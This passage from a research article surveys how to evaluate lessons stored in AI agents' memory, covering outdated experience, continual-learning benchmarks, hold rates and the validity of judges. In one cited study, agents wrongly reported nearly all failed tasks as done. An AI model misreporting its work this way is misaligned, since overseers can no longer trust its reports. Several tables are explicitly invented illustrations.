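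Zhang expects long-running agents to need both raw records and general lessons. Size is one obstacle to keeping records alone. The AppWorld records had to be summaries because full trajectories would have made each entry too long to put in a prompt. Even lessons eventually exceeded the input limit when the model wrote them in batches of eight without seeing earlier ones, because it could not merge them. For now, Zhang recommends keeping selected episodes as evidence and letting the agent decide when a general lesson is worth writing.

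### Lessons that stay the same while the world changes

Keeping the original records protects against bad rewriting, but the records can still go out of date. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which a previously successful choice of tool became wrong. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases, and the third phase reversed what had worked before. An append-only memory, which keeps every entry available, worked well in the first two phases, but in the third its success rate was 21%, compared with 31% for no memory.

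A memory that kept only the latest successful experience also scored 21%. It replaced an old entry only when a new approach succeeded, so an agent that kept following the old entry had no new success to store. A false warning can persist in the same way, by stopping an agent from retrying a tool.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when old entries make memory worse than useless:

ξη > *b*

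Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that it then follows it, and *b* is the gain in success from entries that are still correct. If an agent retrieves outdated advice in half its tasks and follows it 60% of the time, the advice spoils 30% of tasks. The store then does net harm unless its correct entries raise the success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

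These simulations used a fixed program instead of a language model, so they show what happens if an agent acts on outdated entries, but not how often real models do so. Zhou and colleagues tested a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on MemoryAgentBench's lists of contradictory facts. It answered 58% of questions correctly when it had every version of each fact and 89% when it had only the latest. They did not test the model without memory.

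In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested real models on a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each built in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the field for participants was called "attendees" or "guests". Agents first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group did only the final task. The researchers tested every change in both directions, so the switch was not always to the harder version.

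| What the documentation explained | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Everything the agent needed | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The six models did far worse with outdated experience than with none. In the upper row, agents without experience had to guess, for instance, whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, so experience helped as long as it was valid. In the lower row, agents could look the answer up, and sometimes they had already been shown it. Even when the tool's definition listed "guests", experienced agents succeeded only 49% of the time, often because they repeated "attendees" from the earlier call.

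The changes triggered no errors. The calendar accepted the old field name, ignored it and stored an event without participants. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent ended by reporting that the task was done. An agent that wrote lessons from its own reports would have recorded nearly all of these failures as further confirmation of its existing lessons.

Experience also stopped almost all agents from checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was valid, and they referred to the earlier task equally often in both cases. In the main experiment, that experience was the earlier conversation, an accurate record that no model had rewritten. The same failure occurred with memory files, retrieved notes and stored skills, and became more common as agents accumulated more earlier tasks.

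Outdated advice does not always do visible harm. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a shopping procedure that added up the cheapest item in each category. In one task, following it would have cost $8, while a bundle discount brought another pair down to $7. The model chose the $7 pair with and without the procedure. Cao's predicted errors did not appear in any of 32 single runs of this and similar tasks. But every task stated all the prices and discounts, and the model was reading a supplied procedure instead of continuing from an action of its own. The agents that ignored "guests" could also see the correct name, so explicit evidence does not always prevent errors from outdated advice.

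Rewriting can help when facts change, even though it badly damaged the puzzle lessons. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compares memory systems on tasks with revised facts, such as addresses and schedules. Systems that retrieved individual entries presented old and new values side by side, and the agent averaged them, asked which was right or picked the old one. A summary that a model rewrote after every episode worked better, because the new value replaced the old.

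The same replacement can delete information that is still true. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents overwrote their notes at every step. Feedback about a rejected action survived in 25.6% of trajectories after two steps and in 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their notes. A test therefore has to check both that new information takes effect and that valid old information survives. *PAST-Bench* (2026) covers part of this. It replaces an old rule with an authoritative new one, then scores whether the agent uses the new rule and whether the old one still influences it.

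### What to record to tell the two causes apart

An evaluator who sees a lesson stop working needs to vary the text and the world separately. These invented results, out of 20 exports each, are for the lesson about logging in again, before and after the service changed to access keys:

| Text the agent reads | Old service | New service |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 12 | 12 |
| Original: "If an export fails and the login is over an hour old, log in again and retry" | 19 | 9 |
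| Rewritten: "If an export fails, retry" | 13 | 12 |

The original and latest results alone cannot explain the fall from 19 to 12. The column for the old service shows the effect of rewriting alone, which removed six of the seven extra successes. The row for the original text shows the effect of the change in the service, which turned a gain of seven into a loss of three. Restoring the original text now would make results worse, because it misleads agents on the new service, while the rewritten lesson contains too little to mislead them. The row without a lesson is a necessary baseline because a new service may be easier or harder for every agent.

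Filling in such a table requires records that many memory stores do not keep:

- every version of the lesson, with its date
- the episodes and older lessons that each version came from
- the original trajectories
- the state of the tools, interface and documentation at each date
- results on comparable tasks without the lesson, before and after the decline

Cao ran into the first gap in an earlier phase of that work, when the code for a shopping site changed across six versions of the interface while the stored procedure reportedly stayed the same. Nobody had saved a copy of the procedure at each version, so Cao could not prove that its text was unchanged. The later experiments used a checksum to identify the exact text.

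Some recent systems keep parts of this record. The instructions in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) require the model to list the parent lessons and recent drafts behind each lesson it writes, so a bad merger can be traced. *MoM* (2026) describes stores that retain superseded entries. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) compares an agent's results with a running no-memory baseline. If an unchanged lesson loses its advantage over that baseline, rewriting cannot be the reason.

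The old service is often no longer available, so the left-hand column of the table is empty unless someone ran those tests at the time. Evaluators can still find a faulty rewrite by checking the lesson against the trajectories, much as Claude corrected its note about Mt. Moon by checking the session logs. Detecting an outdated lesson requires a new trial on the current service, because the lesson will still match logs from the old one.

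## Following lessons through long runs of tasks

A test of a single lesson usually covers a few tasks and leaves the rest of the memory store unchanged. The store grows over weeks of work, and more lessons can affect each decision. One lesson may cancel another or repair the damage it does. Lessons also influence what the agent experiences next, as the false note about Mt. Moon did in the Pokémon runs, and those experiences affect which lessons it writes next. A lesson can therefore pass a test on the day the agent writes it and lower the agent's results a month later.

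Several recent benchmarks test agents on long sequences of tasks. Their scores measure the performance of the whole agent or the combined effect of its memory store, but almost never the effect of a single lesson.

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a stream of 200 puzzles from 25 rules for turning one coloured grid into another. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new input grid, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer. This gives 25 first encounters and 175 returns. The median gap before a return is five puzzles, and the longest is 141. Every puzzle starts a new conversation and comes with a label for its rule, so the agent can tell which rule has come back.

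The agent starts with the input grid alone and can request up to eight demonstrations, which are solved examples of the rule. It can also submit up to eight wrong answers, and learns only whether each answer was right. Each demonstration and each wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and an unsolved puzzle counts as using all 16. An agent that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle has used 4 points, or 25% of its budget. An agent that remembers the rule can solve the puzzle without using any points.

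To separate learning from existing ability, Lenton and colleagues run the same agent through the same stream with its memory wiped before every puzzle. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

U is the average share of the budget that the agent uses with its memory, and U₀ is the average share it uses when its memory is wiped. U* is the average share it would use with perfect memory, when it would use as much as the wiped agent the first time each rule appears and nothing afterwards. Suppose the wiped agent uses 40% of the budget on every puzzle. With perfect memory, the agent would use 5% on average, because it would use any budget on only 25 of the 200 puzzles. If the agent used 26% with its actual memory, its share learned would be 14/35, or 0.40. The share learned is negative if the agent uses more of the budget with its memory than without it.

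After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give the agent two tests of 100 puzzles each. The memorization test uses four new inputs for each of the 25 familiar rules, and the generalization test uses 100 rules the agent has not seen. The score on each test is (U₀ − U)/U₀, the share of the wiped agent's spending that memory saves. Because only the memory differs, these scores measure the effect of the whole store on one agent.

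The most useful comparison is with a very simple memory. A program saves every demonstration that the agent has paid for and shows it again, free of charge, whenever the same rule returns. This cache contains only records, so a store of lessons should do better if the lessons are any good. The table gives the share of spending saved for two models, using the first run of each method:

| What carries over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B, memorization | Qwen3.5-9B, generalization | GLM-5.3 Flash, memorization | GLM-5.3 Flash, generalization |
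|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Demonstrations and one tested program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The agent's notes, with expert instructions | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Changes to the model's parameters | 0.57 | 0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

When the models wrote their own notes, both saved less than the cache did. GLM's result varied between runs, and over three runs its notes saved 0.25, about half as much as the cache. Qwen's result is weaker evidence about its notes, because Qwen had trouble using the agent software at all. In every version that relied on notes, about half or more of Qwen's puzzles in the stream ended early, nearly always because it stopped giving readable actions.

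The agent's expert instructions were to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it, and run it when the rule appeared again. With these instructions, GLM performed nearly as well as the program library in the second row, which does the same thing automatically. So GLM could write useful lessons for these puzzles, but without instructions it did not write them in a form it could easily reuse.

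No method that stored notes or programs helped much with unfamiliar rules, even though all the rules in the stream and in the test draw on similar basic operations, such as finding the background colour. The only measurable saving, 0.08 over three runs and many repeated tests, came from GLM's own notes. The researchers told GLM to store small functions that several programs could share, but of the 75 it had stored by the end, only one was used by more than one program. They also gave GLM a ready-made library of the basic operations, which it rarely used.

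Training Qwen to imitate GLM's replies raised the number of unfamiliar rules it solved from about 19 to 49 in 100. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the software.

### Skills that loaded on almost every return

Lenton and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses, the programs that run a model's actions and manage its memory. One of them, hermes-agent, stores its lessons as skill files and instructs the model to load any that match the task. The model loaded a skill on all 175 returns at both low and medium reasoning effort, and on 174 at high effort. Although this agent would have scored almost perfectly on a test of recall, its memory produced no measurable saving on the returns at any of the three effort levels.

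The skills did change how the agent worked. At low effort, it used its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory and 15.4 times without, and it bought 0.72 more demonstrations per return. These changes didn't help the agent, perhaps because most of the skills contained general advice about solving puzzles.

At low effort, hermes-agent also kept 41 files named after particular puzzles. On 46 returns, the agent retrieved something that named the puzzle in front of it:

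| Returns at low effort | Number | Solved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved a note naming the puzzle | 46 | 52% | 72.7% |
| Agent retrieved no such note | 129 | 81% | 37.8% |

After turns with ten or more rounds of tool use, hermes-agent reviews its work and writes notes. Difficult puzzles take more rounds, so the agent may have written more notes on puzzles it was already likely to fail. Its failures on those puzzles don't necessarily show that the notes misled it.

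The other results suggest that difficulty explains at least part of the gap. If the notes had caused all of it, the memory would have raised the agent's average use of its budget by about 8 points over the whole stream. The measured increase at low effort was 3.2 points, averaged over this stream and two others with the same puzzles in a different order, and it could have been due to chance. A direct test would compare the same 46 returns with and without the notes. The wiped agent played those puzzles, but Lenton and colleagues do not report its results for them separately.

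A similar comparison in another harness, prime-agent, is more informative. GLM had saved at least one rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. At the start of each puzzle, prime-agent showed GLM up to six entries from its store. It chose them before either had any information about the puzzle. GLM had a relevant entry in its store on 154 returns, and prime-agent showed it a relevant entry on 40 of them. GLM solved all 40 and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it solved 108 and used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% it used on returns with its memory wiped.

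Prime-agent picked the entries without seeing the puzzle, so it could not have deliberately favoured easy ones. Some bias is still possible because GLM had rewritten certain rules up to nine times, which gave those rules more chances to appear. But the result suggests that many of GLM's lessons were useful and that the harness failed to show them when they were needed. A low score for the whole store could have come from either this failure or bad lessons.

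### Work assignments in five levels

Puzzles leave out much of what makes office work hard, such as messy files and changing requirements. For *Continual Learning Exam*, more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks based on their own work. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next.

In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then measures the errors in a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, checks the result for security problems, and writes a notice for customers. Later levels draw on the list and tests from earlier ones. To pass a level, the agent must satisfy every item on a hidden checklist, which averages about 27 items.

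The developers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Each worked through all 120 tasks in a fixed order and could keep its memories and skills from one task to the next. In one run, the agent could submit only once per level. In a second run, it could revise a failed submission once after learning which category of requirement it had missed.

Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. In the second run it passed the first level of 103 tasks and completed all five levels of 28. This looks like a steep decline, but an agent that fails a level never attempts the ones above it, and the benchmark counts those as failures too. The pass rate among levels that Opus 5 actually reached is more informative:

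| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

After the first level there is no steady fall. The tasks that reach level 4 probably suit the agent, so this does not show that it learned, but the low completion rate is not evidence that it forgot its lessons.

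The score measures the performance of the whole agent, so it does not isolate the effect of stored lessons. The developers acknowledge that measuring the value of knowledge kept between tasks would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task, and they do not report one. Even that run would not show how much lessons contribute within a task, because the agent's earlier files and application records remain available from level to level. The agent could reread its list of bug fixes, for example, without having stored a lesson about them.

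The second run also does not isolate learning from feedback, because the agent received an extra attempt along with the diagnosis. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. This gap is hard to interpret because the two harnesses differ in how they run the model and its tools as well as in how they manage memory.

### Hold and regression rates

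In their study of simulated banking requests, Tablan and colleagues use a hold rate to measure whether an agent keeps its earlier gains:

hold rate = passed attempts followed by another pass / passed attempts followed by any further attempt

The regression rate is how often an agent fails a request that it passed the last time, which equals 1 minus the hold rate. Each agent went through the same 97 requests four times, finishing each round before starting the next. Between two attempts at the same request, it could therefore add lessons from all the others.

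Besides the agents that received the correct solution after a failure, the study included one that learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, this agent could record what to avoid but not guess at the right action. The published results for each request give these counts for Mistral Large:

| What the agent learned from | Requests solved at least once | Passes followed by another attempt | Passed again | Hold rate | Regression rate |
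|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Success or failure only | 16 | 26 | 23 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Corrected solutions | 32 | 43 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The agent in the top row stored no lessons, yet it repeated 61% of its successes. Nine of the 11 repeats came from three requests that it solved every time. A hold rate therefore needs a baseline, because it partly measures how many of an agent's successes come from easy tasks.

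The hold rate alone is also a poor reason to prefer the agent in the middle row, which held its gains best. An agent that solves one easy request four times has a perfect hold rate. The agent with corrected solutions solved twice as many requests at least once, including many hard ones that it solved on one attempt and failed on the next. The counts are small too, with only three regressions in the middle row. For Claude Sonnet 5, corrected solutions raised the hold rate from 0.70 to 0.83, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

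A regression alone is not enough to identify a bad lesson. For example, Mistral solved one request on two of four attempts without lessons, on three when it learned from success or failure, and on none with corrected solutions. A misleading lesson could have caused those failures, but so could chance or a failed search. The hold rate measures the agent's performance, and comparing it with the baseline gives a rough idea of how much the whole store of lessons contributed.

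The study also provides little evidence about how lessons interact, because most requests depend on a rule of their own. By the end of the first round, an agent had lessons from nearly all the other requests, but its first attempts still succeeded about as often as they did without lessons. Lessons from one request therefore rarely helped or hindered work on another.

### Task order and dependent tasks

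The order of tasks can change what an agent learns from them. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned existing test sets into sequences and compared memory methods on the same models. ExpRAG, a simple method, retrieves records of similar earlier tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 77% of ALFWorld's household tasks when they ran from easy to hard and 87% when they ran from hard to easy. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 37% and 51%. The scores of ReMem, one of the memory designs in BenchTrace, changed by five points or fewer between the two orders.

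Wei and colleagues suggest that experience from hard tasks transfers better. Whatever the reason, a score from one order may not hold for another.

They also report that most methods got notably worse when the store kept failed attempts along with successful ones. But in their figures for the two sets of tasks they tested, most of the older methods hardly changed, while ExpRAG with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59% to 25% on ALFWorld. ExpRAG places past attempts directly in the model's input, which may make it more vulnerable to bad examples. The scores are for each memory method as a whole, so they do not show which stored entries lowered performance.

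In most of these sequences, an agent can solve a later task without remembering an earlier one. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes later subtasks depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, for example, the agent buys a television in one session and has to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. GPT-5-mini completed an average of 16% of tasks across the benchmark when it could read its whole history. It completed 12% with ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, and 20% with a search for similar passages in the raw history. Every method did worse as the chain of subtasks grew longer.

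Lessons may be a poor fit for some of this work, since the agent often needs an exact detail, such as the size of the television. External memory did help with web searches, where the histories were very long. He and colleagues also report consistent gains in mathematics and physics, but the dedicated memory systems did worse in both subjects than GPT-5-mini with its full history. They averaged 16% in mathematics and 33% in physics, compared with 21% and 50% for GPT-5-mini.

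MemoryArena scores the agent and its memory together, and He and colleagues leave the analysis of individual memory operations to future work. Very hard tasks can also make good memories hard to tell from bad ones. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the travel-planning tasks with many kinds of memory. Even with credit for partly correct plans, every version scored between 2.6% and 4.0%.

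### A record for each lesson

None of these benchmarks follows every lesson from its first version to its last. Spark, a memory system by Tablan and colleagues, keeps some of the information needed to do this. After each request, the agent rates the lessons it retrieved, and the ratings affect how prominently those lessons appear in later searches. If an agent submits a lesson that is already in the store, Spark adds it to the existing one as supporting evidence. A rule that combines two earlier ones includes a reference to the rule it replaces.

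But the agent's instructions base its ratings on the outcome. After a success, it counts any lesson that pointed towards the successful action as correct. Under the same rule, every successful split export would raise the rating of the false export lesson.

Lenton and colleagues come closer to judging single lessons in one experiment, where the lessons were programs that GLM wrote for Qwen to use. For the last 50 puzzles in the stream, they checked which programs Qwen had opened and whether those programs were correct. Qwen opened a correct program before buying a demonstration on 22 puzzles, but solved only 14 of them without buying one. On two of the other eight, it had made a mistake when retyping the grid.

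A fuller record would show, for each lesson, when the agent wrote it and from what evidence, when the agent read it and what effect it had each time, what later contradicted it, and when the agent revised it. The following illustration combines published measures and uses invented results. It takes the effect formula that Tang and colleagues use and applies it to one task at a time, so the effect is +1 if the lesson turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it made no difference.

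The agent in the export example works through ten tasks and writes four lessons:

- **Split:** "Large files fail, so split them first."
- **One piece:** "The auditors need files in one piece."
- **Login:** "If an export fails, check the login and renew it if it has expired."
- **Limit:** "Split a file only if it exceeds a size limit that the service states."

In the urgent tasks, an agent misses the deadline if it has to search for the cause of an error. As before, splitting takes long enough for an expired login to be renewed in the meantime. This stops being true in task 8, when the agent moves to a faster machine.

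| Task | Situation | Lessons read | Result | Result with an empty store | Effect of each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large file, expired login | None | Solved | Solved | None read |
| 2 | Large file, valid login | Split | Solved | Solved | Split 0 |
| 3 | Urgent large file, expired login | Split | Solved | Failed | Split +1 |
| 4 | Large file for the auditors, valid login | Split | Failed | Solved | Split −1 |
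| 5 | Urgent small file, expired login | None | Failed | Failed | None read |
| 6 | Large file for the auditors, valid login | Split, One piece | Solved | Solved | Split 0, One piece +1 |
| 7 | Urgent small file, expired login | Login | Solved | Failed | Login +1 |
| 8 | Urgent large file, expired login, faster machine | Split, Login | Solved | Failed | Split 0, Login +1 |
| 9 | Large file, size limit shown on the upload page | Limit | Solved | Solved | Limit 0 |
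| 10 | Large file for the auditors, valid login | Limit, One piece | Solved | Solved | Limit 0, One piece 0 |

Sorting the same run by lesson gives the record:

| Lesson | Written | Evidence | Read in tasks | Total effect | Contradicted | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | After task 1 | One failed export, then two successful halves | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | In task 6, a whole large file went through; in task 8, split files failed | After task 8, replaced by Limit |
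| One piece | After task 4 | The auditors rejected a split file | 6, 10 | +1 | No | No |
| Login | After task 5 | The login page showed an expired login | 7, 8 | +2 | No | No |
| Limit | After task 8 | The results of tasks 6 and 8 | 9, 10 | 0 | No | No |

Split is false, and the other three lessons are correct in this example. The record then gives these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
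|---|---|---|
| Correct lessons among all those written | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Readings in which the lesson was correct | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Net effect per reading | (4 gains − 1 loss) / 11 | +0.27 |
| Harm rate for all lessons | 1 of 11 readings | 9% |
| Harm rate for Split | 1 of 5 readings | 20% |

The store contains only correct lessons by the end, but nearly half of all readings were of the false lesson. Split also looks much better if the evaluator counts only outcomes, because the agent succeeded in four of the five tasks where it read that lesson, even though the lesson's gains and losses cancel out.

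### Effects that single readings miss

An evaluator cannot add up the effects of separate lessons to get the effect of the store. In this record, the individual effects total +3, but the agent solved eight tasks with its store and would have solved six without it, a gain of 2. The difference comes from task 6, where the One piece lesson stopped the agent from following the Split lesson. With neither lesson, the agent would have sent the file whole and succeeded anyway. One piece was useful there only because the store also contained Split, a bad lesson. By task 10, the agent had replaced Split, and One piece no longer made a difference.

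Removing a lesson from one task at a time also fails to measure its effect on later experience. Suppose the agent had never stored Split. It would have failed task 3, where the login had expired. If it had then looked for the cause and written the Login lesson, it would have had that lesson two tasks earlier and could have solved task 5. It would also have solved task 4 by sending the file whole. In this version of events, the agent solves nine tasks instead of eight. Storing Split therefore reduced the agent's successes over the whole run by one, even though its total effect across its five readings was zero.

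To measure that loss, an evaluator would have to restart the run from the point where the agent wrote the lesson, leave the lesson out, and let the agent write whatever it writes instead. The two runs soon contain different lessons, so the evaluator needs several runs of each kind to separate the lesson's effect from chance. Even the simpler record could take 1,200 extra episodes in Continual-ARC, where prime-agent showed GLM up to six entries at the start of each of the 200 puzzles and each entry would have to be removed in turn. With repeats, it could take several times that many.

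Testing a random sample of readings would take less work. If an evaluator tested 100 readings and found harm in nine, the estimated harm rate would be 9%, give or take about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a store in which a quarter of readings do harm. Sampling would miss most of the individual lessons responsible, so an evaluator would still need to look more closely at lessons that the agent reads often or that later results contradict.

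## How far the measurements themselves can be trusted

An estimated harm rate depends on a verdict about each episode and on a comparison that isolates the lesson's effect. If either is faulty, the number may reflect something else, such as a lenient judge or a lucky run. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for properties that no single observation defines, such as proneness to anxiety.

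In one example, students who score high on a test also have sweatier palms after hearing that they failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. If it measured ambition, scores should also correlate with vocational aims, so finding no correlation makes that explanation much less likely. An evaluator who concludes that a memory store contains useful lessons has to rule out rival explanations in the same way.

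*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from this tradition: whether tests of the same property give similar results (convergent validity), and whether tests of different properties give different ones (discriminant validity). A test of diagnosis should therefore agree more closely with reruns that confirm the cause than with recall scores. If it agrees equally well with both, it may only be measuring how capable the model is.

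Many language-model benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers published at major conferences from 2018 to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

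### Who decides that a lesson is true

The verdict can come from people, a model judge or a program. Most research on judges tests whether they can tell if an agent completed its task, which is easier than telling whether a lesson is true. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected expert labels for 1,302 web-agent trajectories in *AgentRewardBench*. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did the same for 931 phone-agent trajectories in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*.

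Two other studies collected more detailed judgments, on individual steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step of long computer tasks. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had models flag and explain errors in agents' steps, then asked data scientists whether the models had located and explained each error correctly.

| Question | Source | Two people | Best model judge |
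|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the web task? | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% agreement | 69.8% of its "success" verdicts correct |
| Did the agent complete the phone task? | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 88.4% agreement | 90.9% of all verdicts correct |
| Did this step complete a subgoal? | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did this step make progress? | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 94.1 | 74.7 |
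| Was the subgoal possible? | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Where did the agent make an error? | Pisupati and colleagues | Not given separately | 88% |
| Why was it an error? | Pisupati and colleagues | Not given separately | 65% |

The three rows without percentages use a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect. The measures differ too much to compare every row, but within the last two studies, model judges do nearly as well as people at telling whether something happened, and much worse on questions that resemble diagnosis.

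Judges' errors about whether a subgoal was possible matter particularly for lessons. In OSWorld-Pro, people marked 15.3% of the labels as concerning an impossible subgoal, while the strongest judge marked 5.1%. A judge that misses impossible subgoals would attribute failures caused by the environment to the agent, and might approve a lesson that makes the same mistake.

The headline figure of 65% may be too high. In the counts that Pisupati and colleagues publish, totaled across all tasks, the best judge correctly explained 60% of the errors it flagged. That judge also flagged far fewer errors than the runner-up, which makes a high share of correct flags easier to achieve. The judges were open models from 2025, so current models may do better.

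Clear criteria help in judging whether an agent succeeded. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89% of 128 trajectories. In *iPrefBench* (2026), where the judge checked explicit criteria, agreement was 97% on 100 trajectories. But human annotators may disagree with each other about whether an agent's reasoning is sound. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators agreed almost perfectly on task accuracy (κ = 0.96) but only moderately on whether an agent's plan for validating its explanation was sound (κ = 0.46).

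Even agreement among experts would not prove them right. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with this rating, the error may be in the rating. Likewise, experts who read the trajectory of the failed export could all agree on the wrong cause.

Programs avoid some of these problems but can be too strict. The official rules for the web tasks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. For example, they could reject a run in which the agent found a different but valid listing. A lesson that teaches an unexpected but valid method could therefore look harmful. Pisupati and colleagues also found a data task in which the program rejected correct averages because the agent had rounded them to two decimal places, although the task did not specify a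 precision. A lesson such as "Never round" would raise the score on that task without improving the analysis.

The best way to settle a disputed diagnosis is a controlled rerun, because a program then only has to check whether the export succeeded. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted them more than touch because the readings were more regular. Researchers could come to trust controlled reruns over expert labels for the same reason.

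Which errors matter also depends on how a verdict is used. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that judges with higher overall accuracy ranked agents more reliably, while the share of "success" verdicts that were correct did not predict ranking quality. That share matters more when an agent writes lessons, because an agent that mistakes a failure for a success may store the failed approach as a strategy.

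### Which part of the system deserves the credit

Suppose the verdicts are correct and the agent does better with its memory. The gain could come from the content of a lesson, the search that found it, the extra text in the input or the particular model reading it. These invented results separate the first three:

| What the agent reads besides the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
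| Irrelevant text of the same length and format as the lesson | 56% |
| The lesson, placed directly in the input | 68% |
| Whatever the memory system retrieves | 62% |

The extra text lowers the score by 4 points, the lesson's content raises it by 12, and imperfect retrieval lowers it by 6. An evaluator who compared only the top and bottom rows would see a gain of 2 points and might discard a good lesson instead of fixing the retrieval.

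Irrelevant text is an imperfect control because it may distract the model more than a relevant lesson does. General advice of the same length, such as a paragraph about working carefully, is a useful second control. If that advice raises the score as much as the lesson does, the lesson's specific content added nothing. Zhao and colleagues used a similar control in their safety experiments.

To see how much the result depends on which model reads the lesson, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison with each model, using that model's own score without the lesson as the baseline. Output format can also distort the result. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular format, so a lesson may raise the score only by correcting the format of the answers. They suggest testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries.

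Comparisons between memory systems need further controls. In their controlled comparisons, Tang and colleagues gave every system the same model, tools, storage limit, number of retrieved entries and number of update attempts. Otherwise, a system could score higher because it reads more text or makes more attempts. The raw-trajectory control separates the effect of a lesson from the effect of the experience behind it. In BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues also control which experience the agent gets.

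Tang and colleagues also cite a standard for planning systems that could help an evaluator find the step at which a lesson stops having an effect. It treats as separate questions whether a component was present, whether it had a chance to act, whether it changed the plan the system carried out, and whether that change improved the result. The skills that hermes-agent wrote in Continual-ARC, for example, changed how the agent worked but did not improve its results.

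### How many tasks a comparison needs

A measured gain can also be luck. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks without a lesson and 65% with it, and the evaluator tests each version on a separate random set of tasks. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. The number of tasks needed for each version is

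*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.625 × 0.375) + 0.84 √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. The average success rate is 0.625, and the difference to detect is 0.05. The evaluator therefore needs about 2,940 episodes in total. With only 50 tasks per version, the smallest rise the same test would reliably detect is from 60% to about 85%.

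Running both versions on the same tasks can save much of this work, because some tasks are easy or hard for both. The result then depends on *d*, the share of tasks that one version solves and the other fails:

*n* = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − 0.05²)]² / 0.05²

| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, as if the two results were unrelated | About 1,470 | About 2,940 |
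| 25% | About 780 | About 1,560 |
| 15% | About 470 | About 940 |

In the bottom row, the lesson turns 10% of tasks from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures. Pairing reduces the number of episodes needed by about two thirds, but it doesn't help if the agent's results on the same task are unrelated between runs. Tang and colleagues therefore also match the random seeds of the two runs where the environment allows it. When they repeated tests with different seeds, the lessons their rule accepted nearly always kept helping, while many rejected ones switched between helping and harming.

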